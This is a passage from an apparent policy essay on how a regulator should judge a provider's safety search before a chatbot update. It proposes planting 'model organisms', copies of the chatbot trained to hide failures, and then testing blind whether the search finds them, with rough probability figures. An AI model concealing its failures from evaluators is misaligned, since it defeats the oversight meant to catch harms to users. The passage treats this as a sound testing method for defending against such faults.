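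The provider should carry most of the burden of proof, because it has the old version and the training data, and it profits from the update. But no provider can prove that its model has no unknown faults, so a regulator that demanded such proof could block every update. It is more reasonable to require the provider to show that its search would probably have found a serious problem.

The provider could test whether its usual search finds unflagged risks by training several copies of the chatbot to hide failures, each in a different way, and mixing them with normal copies. Testers would then run the search without knowing which copies were which. The Code already lists "model organisms" among its examples of evaluation methods. These are models that researchers have given a particular behaviour in order to study it.

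The results would help the AI Office judge how much reassurance to take from a search that finds nothing. Suppose it initially puts the chance that the update has caused a serious side effect at 20%. If the search detects 80% of the planted faults but finds nothing in the real chatbot, that chance falls to about 5%. With a detection rate of 20%, it falls only to about 17%. These figures are rough, because the initial 20% is a guess and accidental faults may be harder to find than planted ones.

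After a convincing search, the AI Office should need a specific reason to delay the update, such as an incident or an outside researcher's finding. If the search misses most of the planted faults, the provider should not be able to rely on having found nothing. It could improve the search or, until it has better evidence, limit the chatbot to tasks where someone checks the results.
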